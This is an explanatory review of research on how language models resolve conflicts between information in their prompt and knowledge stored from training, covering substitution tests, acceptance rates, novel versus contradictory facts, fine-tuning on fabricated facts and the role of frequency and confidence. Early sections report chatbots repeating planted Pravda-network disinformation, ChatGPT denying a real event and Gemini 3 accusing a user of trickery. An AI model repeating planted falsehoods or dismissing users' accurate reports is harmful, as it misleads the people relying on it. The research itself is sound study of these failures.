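# How language models decide whether to accept new information in their context that conflicts with what they already know

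## Two sources for an answer, and how researchers set them against each other

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The answer to a factual question can come from the model's stored knowledge, which it learned in training and can recall without help from the prompt. It can also come from the context, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, documents, search results and the conversation so far. Researchers usually call stored knowledge "parametric" because it sits in the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When the context and stored knowledge give different answers, researchers call this a context-memory conflict.

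A conflict of this kind made news in January 2026. On 3 January, United States forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and within hours the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the raid. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), reports that ChatGPT's reply began "That didn't happen". The version Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, meaning it had no training data from after that date. Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, quotes more of the reply, which attributed the supposed confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. The question correctly assumed that the raid had happened, but ChatGPT rejected that premise in favour of knowledge that was sixteen months old.

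Two days after the raid, CJR's partner, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, put the same question to ChatGPT. This time the system searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center blames the software that controls when ChatGPT searches, which seems a fair criticism of the product. The two answers also serve as a rough experiment, because OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The model's stored knowledge probably stayed the same, and its answer changed only when the context included news reports as well as the premise of the user's question. Google's Gemini 3 behaved in much the same way during early testing. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had training data only through 2024 and no internet connection, and that its replies accused the researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery over the date. Once the model had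 access to live information, it produced an apology.

Models that readily accept what their context says can also spread misinformation. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on a fabricated story from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that flood the internet with disinformation so that AI systems will pick it up. Six of the ten repeated the story as fact, The Decoder reported. A year earlier most chatbots had declined most questions about news and politics, but by 2025 they answered every prompt, many of them with the help of web search. Over the same period, the share of Gemini's replies that contained false information rose from 7 to 17 percent, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). More recent evidence is mixed. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*,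 found that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. In the same month the British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) still got misinformation from several models when they asked about false claims then circulating online.

### Where an answer comes from inside the network

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Training and context both affect these probabilities, and there is no separate step for looking up a fact or judging the prompt. After the words "The capital of Poland is", a typical model gives "Warsaw" a high probability. If the text has already stated that the capital of Poland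 is London, "London" gains probability because texts tend to stay consistent.

Later sections refer to three parts of the network. The residual stream is a vector (a long list of numbers) at each position in the text, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention heads move information from earlier words to the current position. Feed-forward layers transform each position separately and handle much of the recall of stored facts. Pavlick (2024) says in a lecture that feed-forward layers bring in information from training that the local context lacks, and compares reading the residual stream after each layer to a programmer's "print statement", a line of code that displays an intermediate result.

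The division between attention heads, which handle the context, and feed-forward layers, which handle memory, is not clean. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) cites earlier work in which attention heads also extract stored facts from the position of the subject. One head may therefore copy "London" from the false sentence while another extracts "Warsaw" from the position that holds "Poland".

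Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, the final vector is a sum, and researchers can take the sum apart. Write o_c for what component c adds at the last position, and u_London and u_Warsaw for the vectors that the model uses to score the two words. Leaving aside a final rescaling,

score(London) − score(Warsaw) = Σ_c o_c · (u_London − u_Warsaw).

A component with a positive term pushes towards the answer in the context, and one with a negative term pushes towards the stored answer. Contributions also add up in ordinary recall, when nothing in the context contradicts the stored fact. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favour the correct answer. So even without a conflict, a fact may not come from a single place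 in the network.

### The standard test

Yu and colleagues built their test on capital cities. Each prompt consists of one false sentence and one question: "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" They paired 248 countries with the capitals of the others, which gave 62,992 prompts. This is a substitution conflict, a test that replaces the true answer with a false one of the same type. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, set out the procedure in a general form that works for any subject:

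1. Ask the question q alone: "What is the capital of Poland?"
2. Record the model's reply, M(q), as its stored answer. For most models this is Warsaw.
3. Use the question and the stored answer to write a claim c′ that contradicts that answer, such as "The capital of Poland is London."
4. Put the claim in front of the same question and ask again, which gives a new reply, M(c′, q).
5. Classify the new reply as memory if it repeats Warsaw, as context if it gives London, and as neither if it does anything else.

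The labels record where an answer came from, not whether it is true. If a model replied "Kraków" in the first step, Kraków would be its stored answer, and a later "Kraków" would count as memory. Yu and colleagues simplified this by treating the true capital as the stored answer for every country. This introduces little error for facts as common as capitals, at least with models of reasonable size, but it can make the result unreliable for obscure facts.

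In the fifth step, Yu and colleagues let the model write a sentence and searched it for the two city names, so a reply such as "Warsaw, although the text says London" would satisfy both rules. Their models gave one of the two expected cities at least 80 percent of the time, so up to 20 percent of replies named neither. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models and compared this search with a second method, in which the researcher computes the probability of each of the two candidate answers and takes the larger. The methods agreed closely on how often models answer from memory (a correlation of about 0.98) and less well on how often they answer from context (about 0.73), mainly because a model writing freely sometimes gives a third answer, which the second method cannot record. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not quite interchangeable.

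Longer answers have to be classified differently. Bae and colleagues also tested models on programming problems. They let a model write a solution, picked a function it had used, and stated in the prompt that this function was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. They counted the model's new code as context if it avoided the function and as memory if it still used it. When the prompt also named a replacement, some programs contained both functions and some contained neither, and the researchers put all of these in the third category.

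The main measure in this field is the acceptance rate, the share of all classified replies that give the answer stated in the context. It does not measure whether the network also represents the claim as true.

A model may have a high acceptance rate because it has stored nothing that contradicts the claims, rather than because it defers to the context. Suppose that the context gives a false author for each of 100 books, and that the model can name the real author of only 20 but repeats the false author for 85. If those 85 include all 80 books whose real author it could not name, it accepted only 5 of the 20 claims that contradicted something it had stored, which is an acceptance rate of 25 percent where there was a conflict, compared with 85 percent overall.

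Fouilhé and colleagues found that small models almost never answered from memory when a prompt named a false author for a book. But the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the authors even without a false claim in the prompt, so they had no remembered answer to compete with the false one. For capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85 percent or more, so their replies under conflict do reflect competition between two answers. An acceptance rate means little without the model's rate of recall when it has no context, and preferably it should cover only questions the model can answer from memory.

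Even whether a model "can answer alone" is not always clear. When Fouilhé and colleagues had the same small models choose between the true author and a random other name, with neither in the prompt, the models scored 50 percent or better. The researchers conclude that the parameters still favour the right name. But guessing between two names would also score 50 percent, so results at the bottom of that range are not evidence of knowledge. Still, models probably do store some facts too weakly to produce the answer but strongly enough to favour it over a random alternative.

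### Agreement, novelty and contradiction

Besides correcting a percentage, the baseline lets researchers tell whether a claim in the context agrees with the model's stored answer, contradicts it, or is a novel fact, about which the model has no stored answer. This depends on the model as well as the claim. A false statement about a book's author contradicts what a large model has stored if it has the right name, but is close to a novel fact for a small Pythia model that has stored no name. The two news cases may differ in the same way. The report of Maduro's capture contradicted a great deal of text that described him as the sitting president. The Pravda network's story was invented, and perhaps most of the chatbots had nothing stored that contradicted it, though NewsGuard's audit could not establish this.

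*Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) classifies context slightly differently, as supportive, complementary, conflicting or irrelevant. In its example of complementary context, the model is given the sentence "Z-man was born on earth" and asked the shape of the planet on which Z-man was born. The sentence is new to the model and contradicts nothing it has stored, but the answer also requires the stored fact that the Earth is spherical.

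There is some evidence that familiar, novel and conflicting facts produce different signals inside a network. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) reports that simple classifiers could sort facts into these three groups using GPT-2's internal signals, with accuracy of up to 94.7 percent for the ordinary model and up to 99.5 percent for a copy given extra training on a thousand of the facts. However, the best results used gradients, which are calculated for training updates and do not exist while a model simply reads a prompt. GPT-4 also wrote the novel facts by putting invented names into familiar sentence patterns, so the classifiers may have learned in part to spot unfamiliar names.

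### Conflicts of other kinds

In a 2024 survey, Rongwu Xu and colleagues divided knowledge conflicts into three kinds, a taxonomy that Fouilhé and colleagues, among others, still use. One kind is a contradiction between context and memory. In an inter-context conflict, pieces of the context contradict each other, as when one retrieved document gives an old figure and another gives the current one. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's stored knowledge is inconsistent, and the model gives different answers when the same question is reworded.

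Inter-context conflict has its own research literature. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, divide it into six types, including misinformation, differences in date and differences in perspective, and report that seven models still fell short on their 5,781 test items. The word "memory" can mislead here, because developers of AI agents use it for notes that the software saves and later inserts into the prompt, which makes them part of the context. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore classifies conflicts between an agent's saved memories and its written task instructions as inter-context.

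Intra-memory conflict usually begins in the training data. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created it deliberately by further training models on biographies of invented people, 1,000 of whom had two biographies that differed in one fact, such as the university they attended. In GPT-2 XL, uncertainty about the next word fell through the middle layers, as it did in a copy further trained only on consistent biographies, but then rose from layer 40 of 48. Models can also learn conflicting versions of real facts. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes a dataset that separates static facts from facts that change over time and facts that depend on viewpoint, on the expectation that training texts disagree about the last two.

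The standard test is also harder to interpret when a model's answers are unstable. If the model sometimes gives one answer and sometimes another when nothing contradicts it, a test that asks only once records just one of them as stored. A different answer after a false claim may then be partly due to this instability. Asking the first question several times, in different words, reduces the problem.

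Neither source is right by default. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model that learned in training that Argentina are the men's football world champions, which was true from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final. A prompt that reports the final should override what the model learned, but a false sentence that an attacker has planted in a web page should not. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) sorts cases into four combinations, according to whether the stored knowledge is right and whether the context is right, including the one in which both are wrong. To measure misplaced acceptance, the researchers took questions that the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly alone and added passages to the prompt. Its accuracy on three sets of such questions was between 86 and 94 percent with correct passages, and between 20 and 32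 percent with wrong ones.

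## Novel facts and contradictory facts compared

A model should accept a fact more easily if it contradicts nothing the model already knows, because no recalled answer competes with the one in the context. The same should be true if the model weighs each claim against its prior.

Simple questions are a poor test of whether models accept novel facts more readily than contradictory ones, because many current models accept nearly all contradictory facts. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models received a single document that contradicted what they had learned. Claude followed it 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 97.6 percent, so their acceptance rates for novel facts could be at most 2.4 percentage points higher. Llama was the exception, following the document on only 72 percent of questions about well-known facts. For the other models, a difference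 is more likely to appear in tasks that require more than reading an answer from the document.

### Reasoning from an assumption

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested GPT-4o and the reasoning model GPT-5 with prompts that told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question about causes. They used four kinds of assumption and also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 160 worked examples.

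| What the assumption does | Example | Question | Accuracy without fine-tuning | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90 to 100% | 90 to 100% |
| Adds information | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60 to 75% | about 90% |
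| Contradicts stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | near 50% | only slightly better |
| Has no bearing on the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | high, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 | better than GPT-4o without it |

The models did no better than chance (50 percent) when the assumption contradicted their stored knowledge. Yamin and colleagues describe answers that wavered between the stored fact and the assumed one. GPT-4o had the same problem even when it reasoned step by step before answering.

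The fine-tuning results are perhaps the best evidence here for the central claim. Training GPT-4o on the same 160 examples raised its score on added information to about 90 percent but barely helped with contradictions. If the only problem had been an unfamiliar question format, both scores should have risen. But 160 examples is a small training set, and a larger one might have closed more of the gap.

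Yamin and colleagues doubt that their "added" information was neutral. A model has probably never read about Timmy, but it has some reason to think that rain does not make children eat vegetables. If so, added information is a weaker form of contradiction, and the study compares mild conflict with strong conflict. The way they made the test items supports this. To produce added information, they asked a language model for a strange result that would not normally follow, giving the example of rain leading to more chocolate eating. For contradictions, they asked for the opposite of the real effect, such as cancer leading to a longer life.

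The argument seems right, although the study did not measure those expectations. To measure them, researchers could ask the model about each item before stating the assumption, for example whether rain makes Timmy eat vegetables, and record the probability of "yes". If accuracy rose steadily with that probability, "novel" and "contradictory" facts would lie on one scale. A claim about an unknown person's birthplace would be closer to true novelty, since the model has little reason to favour one town over another.

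The accuracy figures depend not only on whether a model accepts an assumption but also on whether it can combine that assumption with stored knowledge. Yamin and colleagues give the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France but still recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so it could accept the assumption and fail at the recall. When the assumption repeats stored knowledge, the model can ignore it and answer from memory. The fairest comparison in the table is therefore between the added and the contradictory assumptions, since both require the model to combine the assumption with what it already knows.

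The prompt's wording may also have caused some errors. The direct version asked whether one event "logically" causes another and invited the model to extrapolate beyond the given context. A model could reasonably read that as permission to use general knowledge, which would lower its score most where that knowledge contradicts the assumption.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 have also had post-training that rewards factual accuracy, which may make them less likely to reason from false assumptions. To remove that influence, Yamin and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on a random web of invented facts, then fine-tuned them on questions that included a false assumption. These networks made the opposite mistake. They soon learned to repeat whatever the assumption named, and they scored poorly when the assumption was irrelevant to the question. When the researchers instead mixed such questions into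 the original training, accuracy approached 100 percent even on the hardest type. The difficulty with contradictions is therefore probably not built into this kind of network. However, the experiment did not test the small networks on novel facts, so it does not show whether those are easier to handle than contradictory ones.

*ALCUNA* (Yin, Huang and Wan, 2023), an early benchmark, found that models struggle to combine sources even without a contradiction. It uses 3,554 invented organisms, created by altering entries in the Encyclopedia of Life, an online database of species. Each organism inherits some properties from a real parent species, changes or loses others, and takes a few from the parent's relatives. For example, the alcuna has an alpaca's diet but a different body mass.

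The models received a description of the organism and then a question about it. Some questions were only about a property in the description. Others were about a property that the invented organism had changed or lost, so a model that confused the alcuna with the alpaca would give the alpaca's value. The hardest questions also required knowledge that was not in the description. For example, to name an animal that competes with the alcuna's natural enemy, a model has to find in the description that the enemy is the jaguar, then recall that jaguars compete with maned wolves.

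ChatGPT did well on the first two kinds of question, but almost all the models failed to link new facts with stored ones. The four models in that study are long out of date, but the result is still a reason not to treat every wrong answer as a rejection of a fact. Some of the errors on Timmy's vegetables may be failures to combine two facts rather than rejections of either one.

### Documents about changed facts and new ones

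In practice, new information more often reaches models through documents than through assumptions. In *MMKU-Bench*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2026) gave documents and questions about pictures to two models that accept both images and text, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For "updated" facts, they chose questions that both models answered correctly and had GPT-4o write a different answer to each. For "unknown" facts, they used subjects added to Wikipedia between February and November 2025, after both models were released.

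Given a document containing the required information, InternVL answered 67.0 percent of questions correctly on updated facts and 76.0 percent on unknown ones. Qwen scored 69.4 and 79.4 percent. Both models did better on unknown facts, by 9 and 10 points respectively, as the central claim predicts. Unlike most work in this area, the study also tested the models without documents on both kinds of question. They gave the original answer to every updated question but answered only about 5 percent of the unknown ones correctly.

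The errors fit the claim less well. If the models failed because they relied on stored knowledge, they should have given the old answer. InternVL missed the updated answer in 33 percent of all cases and Qwen in 31 percent, but their replies contained the old answer in only 6.5 and 5.0 percent. Old answers can therefore account for at most a fifth of the failures. The conflict may have affected the models less directly, or the updated questions may have been harder.

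There is good reason to suspect that the questions contributed to the gap. The updated facts are mostly about nature, especially plants and birds, while the unknown ones are mostly about celebrities, films and sport. The updates are also invented, such as an animal's habitat moving from Canada to Germany, and the researchers acknowledge that they may differ from real changes. The scoring may also have widened the gap, because a reply counted as correct only if it contained the full expected answer. If models could reproduce one set of answers more easily than the other, the result would look just like a difference in acceptance.

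### The same text with real and invented names

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) avoided differences of topic by replacing the names, numbers and dates in existing texts with invented ones. They used the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, with twelve questions about each. Rules kept the events in order and the totals correct. A question about the number of years between two events, for example, requires the same subtraction in every version. They made ten invented versions of each text, which gave 12,000 questions to compare with the 1,200 originals.

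On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, all nine models did worse on the versions with invented people and places, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine, lost 7.8 points. The models had no stored facts about the invented people and places for the text to contradict, so resistance to contradiction cannot easily explain the loss. Familiar names seem to help a model reason about a text even when the text contains all the information required to answer.

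This comparison is between novel facts and familiar true ones. To test contradiction, Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names and numbers, so that real subjects appeared next to false statements about them. For six of the seven models tested, accuracy was lowest when the researchers replaced 50 to 80 percent of the items, and it recovered by 0.4 to 0.9 points when everything was invented. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7 percent on the original texts, 91.9 percent at 80 percent replacement and 92.3 percent at full replacement.

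Contradiction may therefore have lowered performance slightly more than novelty did, but the researchers caution that these small recoveries do not establish statistical significance. Partly replaced texts also mix real and invented names, which makes them strange in a way that has little to do with contradiction. Still, the gap is below one point here, compared with 9 or 10 points in *MMKU-Bench*. The models and tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that unequal questions produced a good part of the larger gap.

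Another of their experiments does not clearly support the claim. They kept all the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, so a text about a real company or disaster became false. They then looked at questions whose correct answers had not changed, which a model could answer without accepting a false number. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 57.7 percent on these false texts about real subjects and 53.7 percent on fully invented texts. OLMo-3-7B-Think also did better on the false texts, by 2 points, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did half a point worse. For the two OLMo models, familiar names may have helped more than the false numbers hurt.

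As in *MMKU-Bench*, the models seldom made mistakes by repeating the stored fact. Tighidet and colleagues calculated the share of each question's wrong answers that matched the original text, then averaged these shares over all questions. For reasoning questions, the average was between 1.0 and 3.2 percent with everything replaced, and between 2.0 and 3.2 percent for the four models tested with the real names kept. Questions a model never got wrong count as zero, so the average understates the true share of errors that matched the original text, especially for accurate models. Even so, the low figures make it unlikely that plain recall of the old answer caused most of the losses.

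### Restating a claim

The effect almost disappears when a model only has to turn given facts into sentences. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave nine models short lists of facts from Czech and Slovak local knowledge and asked for natural prose. Each fact was written as a subject, relation and object. They made counterfactual lists by swapping in other real names, dates or places of the same type, and fictional lists by inserting invented ones. The models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, which has around 25,000 speakers.

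Another language model, Kimi K3, rated each text from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it followed its list. On the 912 items that existed in all three versions, the average was 4.49 for true facts, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for counterfactual ones. Before rounding, fictional facts scored 0.030 points lower than true ones, and counterfactual facts scored 0.049 points lower. The central claim predicts this order, and the sample is large enough that chance is an unlikely cause, but contradiction lowered the score by only 0.019 points more than novelty did.

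The choice of judge could have led to a very different conclusion. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored the same texts, the penalty for counterfactual facts was 0.177, more than three times as high as with Kimi. Kochelka and colleagues trusted Kimi because its scores agreed better with people's. On 108 texts not used to tune the judges' instructions, agreement with human scores was 0.71 for Kimi and 0.35 for DeepSeek, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

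On the texts that people had also scored, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true facts but by only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. This bias toward true facts is several times the size of the whole penalty. It cannot simply be subtracted from the main result, because the researchers chose those texts to include many difficult cases. But the remaining penalty may come from the judge, and the models may have been equally faithful to true and false lists.

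The study may, however, have missed a real effect because its models did not know the facts. When Kochelka and colleagues asked them to label each list as factual, fictional or counterfactual, their accuracy ranged from 33 to 54 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. A false date for an obscure Czech event does not contradict anything a model knows if it never learned the true date. The researchers therefore also grouped the results by the label each model had given. The large models' scores were still almost identical, at 4.94 for lists they had called factual and 4.92 for lists they had called counterfactual. The medium-sized models did slightly better on lists they had called counterfactual. Only the small models did clearly worse on those lists, but their labelling accuracy was close to chance, so their labels are weak evidence of what they knew.

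A few errors seem to come from the models' stored knowledge. Llama 4 Scout received 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote 1620, the true year. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because he had not yet been born. Such cases were too rare to affect the averages. The larger models scored above 4.9 even on false lists, and telling all the models to treat every list as authoritative made almost no difference.

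These results are compatible with those of Yamin and colleagues because the tasks depend on stored knowledge in different ways. Take the claim that Paris is in Italy. A model can restate it using only words in the prompt, as the instruction tells it to. If the question is "In which country is Paris?", the model must choose between the country in the prompt and the one it recalls. "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?" is harder still, because the model must recall that the tower is in Paris and apply the claim to it, and it may also have stored a direct link between the tower and France. A contradiction can therefore greatly impair a model's inferences while barely affecting its ability to restate the claim. The study by Kochelka and colleagues is strong evidence that current models can report claims they have reason to reject, but much weaker evidence about whether they will reason from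 those claims.

### When training changes the weights

The findings so far concern information in the context, which doesn't change the network's parameters (its weights). A developer can also add a fact by training on it, and then contradictory facts sometimes have the advantage over novel ones. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted false paragraphs into the fine-tuning of PaLM-8B, a Google model, and tracked how long the model retained them. One paragraph absurdly dated the arrival of mammals on Earth to 79 million years ago. Each false paragraph had a mundane version, which used the same keywords in a sensible way, and a scrambled version with the words in random order.

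The model remembered the contradictory paragraphs longest. After as few as ten presentations, it could still predict some of their keywords 10,000 training steps later, while it forgot the mundane and scrambled versions much sooner. The facts that lasted were of intermediate novelty, stranger than ordinary text but more coherent than random words. The finding rests on five false stories, each worded in 200 ways, so it needs a wider test. However, models from 128 million to 24 billion parameters showed the same long-lasting memory for the false stories.

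Part of the reason may be that training changes the network more when a fact is surprising. If a model gives the next word a probability p, the training step pushes that word's score upwards in proportion to 1 − p. The push is therefore about twice as large for an absurd word with a probability of 0.001 as for a sensible word with a probability of 0.5. Coherence must matter too, because scrambled text is also full of improbable words and the model forgot it quickly. Coherence may help because repeated training on a coherent story in many wordings pushes the weights in a consistent direction.

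Surprising facts also spread to places where they do not belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After learning that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion, a model also began to use "vermilion" for human skin, sand and polluted water. The researchers measured this spread by comparing the probability of the keyword after and before training, averaged over unrelated prompts on the same theme:

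spread = average of P_after(keyword | unrelated prompt) / P_before(keyword | unrelated prompt)

A value of 1 means no change on average. The best predictor of how widely a keyword spread was the probability the model gave it, in its own text, before training. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand spread widely, and more probable ones hardly spread. To test whether surprise was a cause of the spread, the researchers rewrote the texts whose keywords had spread most so that they led up to the keyword gradually. This cut the spread by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2 and about 50 percent in two other models, and the models still learned the original text.

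They also put the same 1,320 texts into prompts without training the model on them. The link between surprise and spread was much weaker, though still visible for some keywords. No training step strengthens a contradictory claim in the context, so there is no reason to expect the advantage seen in training to carry over. The studies of fabricated facts therefore do not refute the claim about context, and the evidence from fine-tuning does not support it.

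*MMKU-Bench* tests models both with documents in the context and after fine-tuning. With documents in the context, the models did better on unknown facts than on updated ones. But after full fine-tuning, InternVL answered 35.2 percent of open questions correctly on updated facts and only 17.4 percent on unknown ones, and Qwen scored 38.4 and 18.2 percent. Fu and colleagues suggest that models can revise a fact about a familiar subject more easily than they can learn about a new one. In multiple-choice tests, the models again generally did better on unknown facts. This is probably because a wrong option can trigger recall of an old fact, and the models have no old fact to recall about an unknown subject.

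Updating known facts also did more harm to the model's other abilities. On MME, a broad test of image understanding, InternVL's score fell from 1,688 to 499 after full fine-tuning on updated facts and to 1,091 after fine-tuning on unknown ones. So even within fine-tuning, which kind of fact is easier depends on whether one measures recall, resistance to a tempting wrong option, or harm to other abilities.

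### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A comparison of novel and contradictory facts should first match the difficulty of the task, so that both kinds of fact require the same number of steps and the same amount of recall. *MemoReason* comes closest to this because every version of a text has the same structure. Tighidet and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks compared invented texts with different factual ones, so either memory or the questions could have caused the gap in performance. The task should also be hard enough that models sometimes fail. When models follow 99 percent of contradictions, or score 4.9 out of 5 on false lists, a test can hardly detect an advantage for novel facts.

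The two sets of answers should also match in type, as they do in a substitution conflict, and in length, since long or unusual names are easier to get wrong. If one set is about birds and the other about film stars, as in *MMKU-Bench*, nobody can tell how much of the gap between them comes from prior knowledge.

Both kinds of fact also need to be worded alike, stated with the same confidence, and equally plausible. Plausibility is the hardest to match, because a contradiction can be sensible or absurd. *Task Matters* (2025) distinguishes the two using the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model attributes the grooves to a boulder from an asteroid impact, the claim that Mars's gravity caused them is a plausible contradiction, and the claim that a dance party did is an implausible one. Comparing neutral novel facts with absurd contradictions would exaggerate the effect of contradiction,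 while using odd novel facts, such as Timmy's diet, would hide some of it.

Finally, researchers have to verify that the model has no stored answer to the novel question. A recent date is not enough, because the model can form an expectation about a new event from related earlier ones. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on university protests in April 2024 that were probably too recent for their training data. Most replied that they lacked information, but three answered confidently, perhaps by drawing on similar protests in earlier years. When the researchers supplied two sentences about the events, all nine models used them, and some added facts that the sentences did not contain. When given 50 sentences, they added little. A better check would compare the probabilities of several candidate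 answers, over several wordings, and keep only questions on which the model favours none.

Invented names make it easier to guarantee that a fact is new, but they have the drawback that *MemoReason* measured. Using real but obscure people and places would reduce that drawback but make it harder to prove that the model doesn't already know the fact. Researchers could avoid this trade-off by controlling what the model learns. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) notes that earlier studies of knowledge conflict estimate a model's prior rather than set it. To set it, researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same texts about an invented person, but include the person's birthplace for only one copy. Experiments with synthetic biographies already come close to this. Both copies would then read the same sentence naming a different birthplace and answer the same question.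 The person's name would be equally familiar to both, but the sentence would contradict what one copy had learned and be new to the other.

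## How firmly the stored fact is held

A model can have an answer stored and still abandon it easily when the prompt contradicts it. Its training text may name a country's capital in thousands of documents and a minor film's director in only one or two, so a false sentence in the prompt would probably override the director more easily than the capital. Researchers have no agreed way to read how firmly a model holds a fact from its parameters, so they estimate it from how often the subject appears in text, how much probability the model gives its own answer, and how often people have revised the fact.

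### Frequency and confidence

Yu and colleagues studied whether a model's reliance on a stored fact varies with how often the fact's subject appears in the training data. The Pythia models' training data is public, so the researchers could count how many of its 210 million documents mention each country, each capital, and both together. They then sorted the capital-city prompts into ten groups by frequency. The more often a country appeared in the data, the more often Pythia-1.4B gave its true capital and ignored the false one in the prompt. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, answered from memory more often. As model size increased, this shift appeared first for common countries and then for rarer ones.

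Models were also less likely to accept a false capital if it was a familiar city such as Beijing than if it was an obscure one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. This is probably because "The capital of Poland is Beijing" contradicts two well-learned facts, since the model has also stored Beijing as the capital of China. If so, how often the country appears in the training data measures only part of the conflict.

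One model can learn a common fact better than another does, so a measure taken from the model itself should be more direct. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They first asked each question without a document and calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. Then they supplied a document with the correct answer altered by a set amount, for example by multiplying a dose by a factor from 0.1 to 10.

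When the model's original answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 60.8 percent of the time and Claude Opus 31.3 percent. Models switched less often when the document's answer was further from the truth, and when they had been more confident in their original answer. The researchers could measure confidence for three models. In straight-line fits for each subject area, these models' rate of following the document fell by 10 to 45 percentage points between no confidence and full confidence. The effect was consistent but modest, and confident models still gave up many answers.

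A model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Llama 3 gave its answers an average probability of 0.73, although only 23 percent of them were correct. The probabilities were still useful for choosing between answers. Wu and colleagues ranked each original answer's probability among those of all the original answers, and did the same for the answers given with the document. Keeping the original answer when it ranked higher raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 percent. This cut the rate of wrongly following the document by about two thirds, but raised the rate of wrongly keeping the original answer from 2.1 to 8.5 percent. GPT-4o's probabilities evidently contained information about which source to trust that its ordinary answers did not fully reflect.

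### The capitals test on 31 models

The early work on frequency used small models, one kind of fact and one wording of the question. Fouilhé and colleagues replicated it with 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, including both base and post-trained versions, with up to 32 billion parameters. Their capital-city test had 47,299 prompts about 218 countries, and they added five other relations: athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' founders and headquarters, and countries' official languages. The training data of the newer models is not public, so they estimated a country's frequency from how often its name appears in a general collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia text.

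Larger models answered from memory more often. The rank correlation between size and memory use was 0.53 across all the relations, where 1 would mean that a larger model always used memory more. It was 0.81 for authors and founders, 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages. Small models often do not know authors and founders, so part of the correlation must come from larger models knowing more facts, whether or not they hold each one more firmly. Most of the 31 models could recall capitals and official languages, so the correlations for those two are the better guide to firmness.

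Frequency had a clear effect in 17 of the 31 models. In these models, the rank correlation between a country's frequency and how often the model answered from memory was at least 0.3, and the model answered from memory at least 5 percentage points more often for the most common tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth. Many models met both criteria easily. Pythia-12B, for example, answered from memory in 10.9 percent of cases for the rarest countries and 74.5 percent for the most common.

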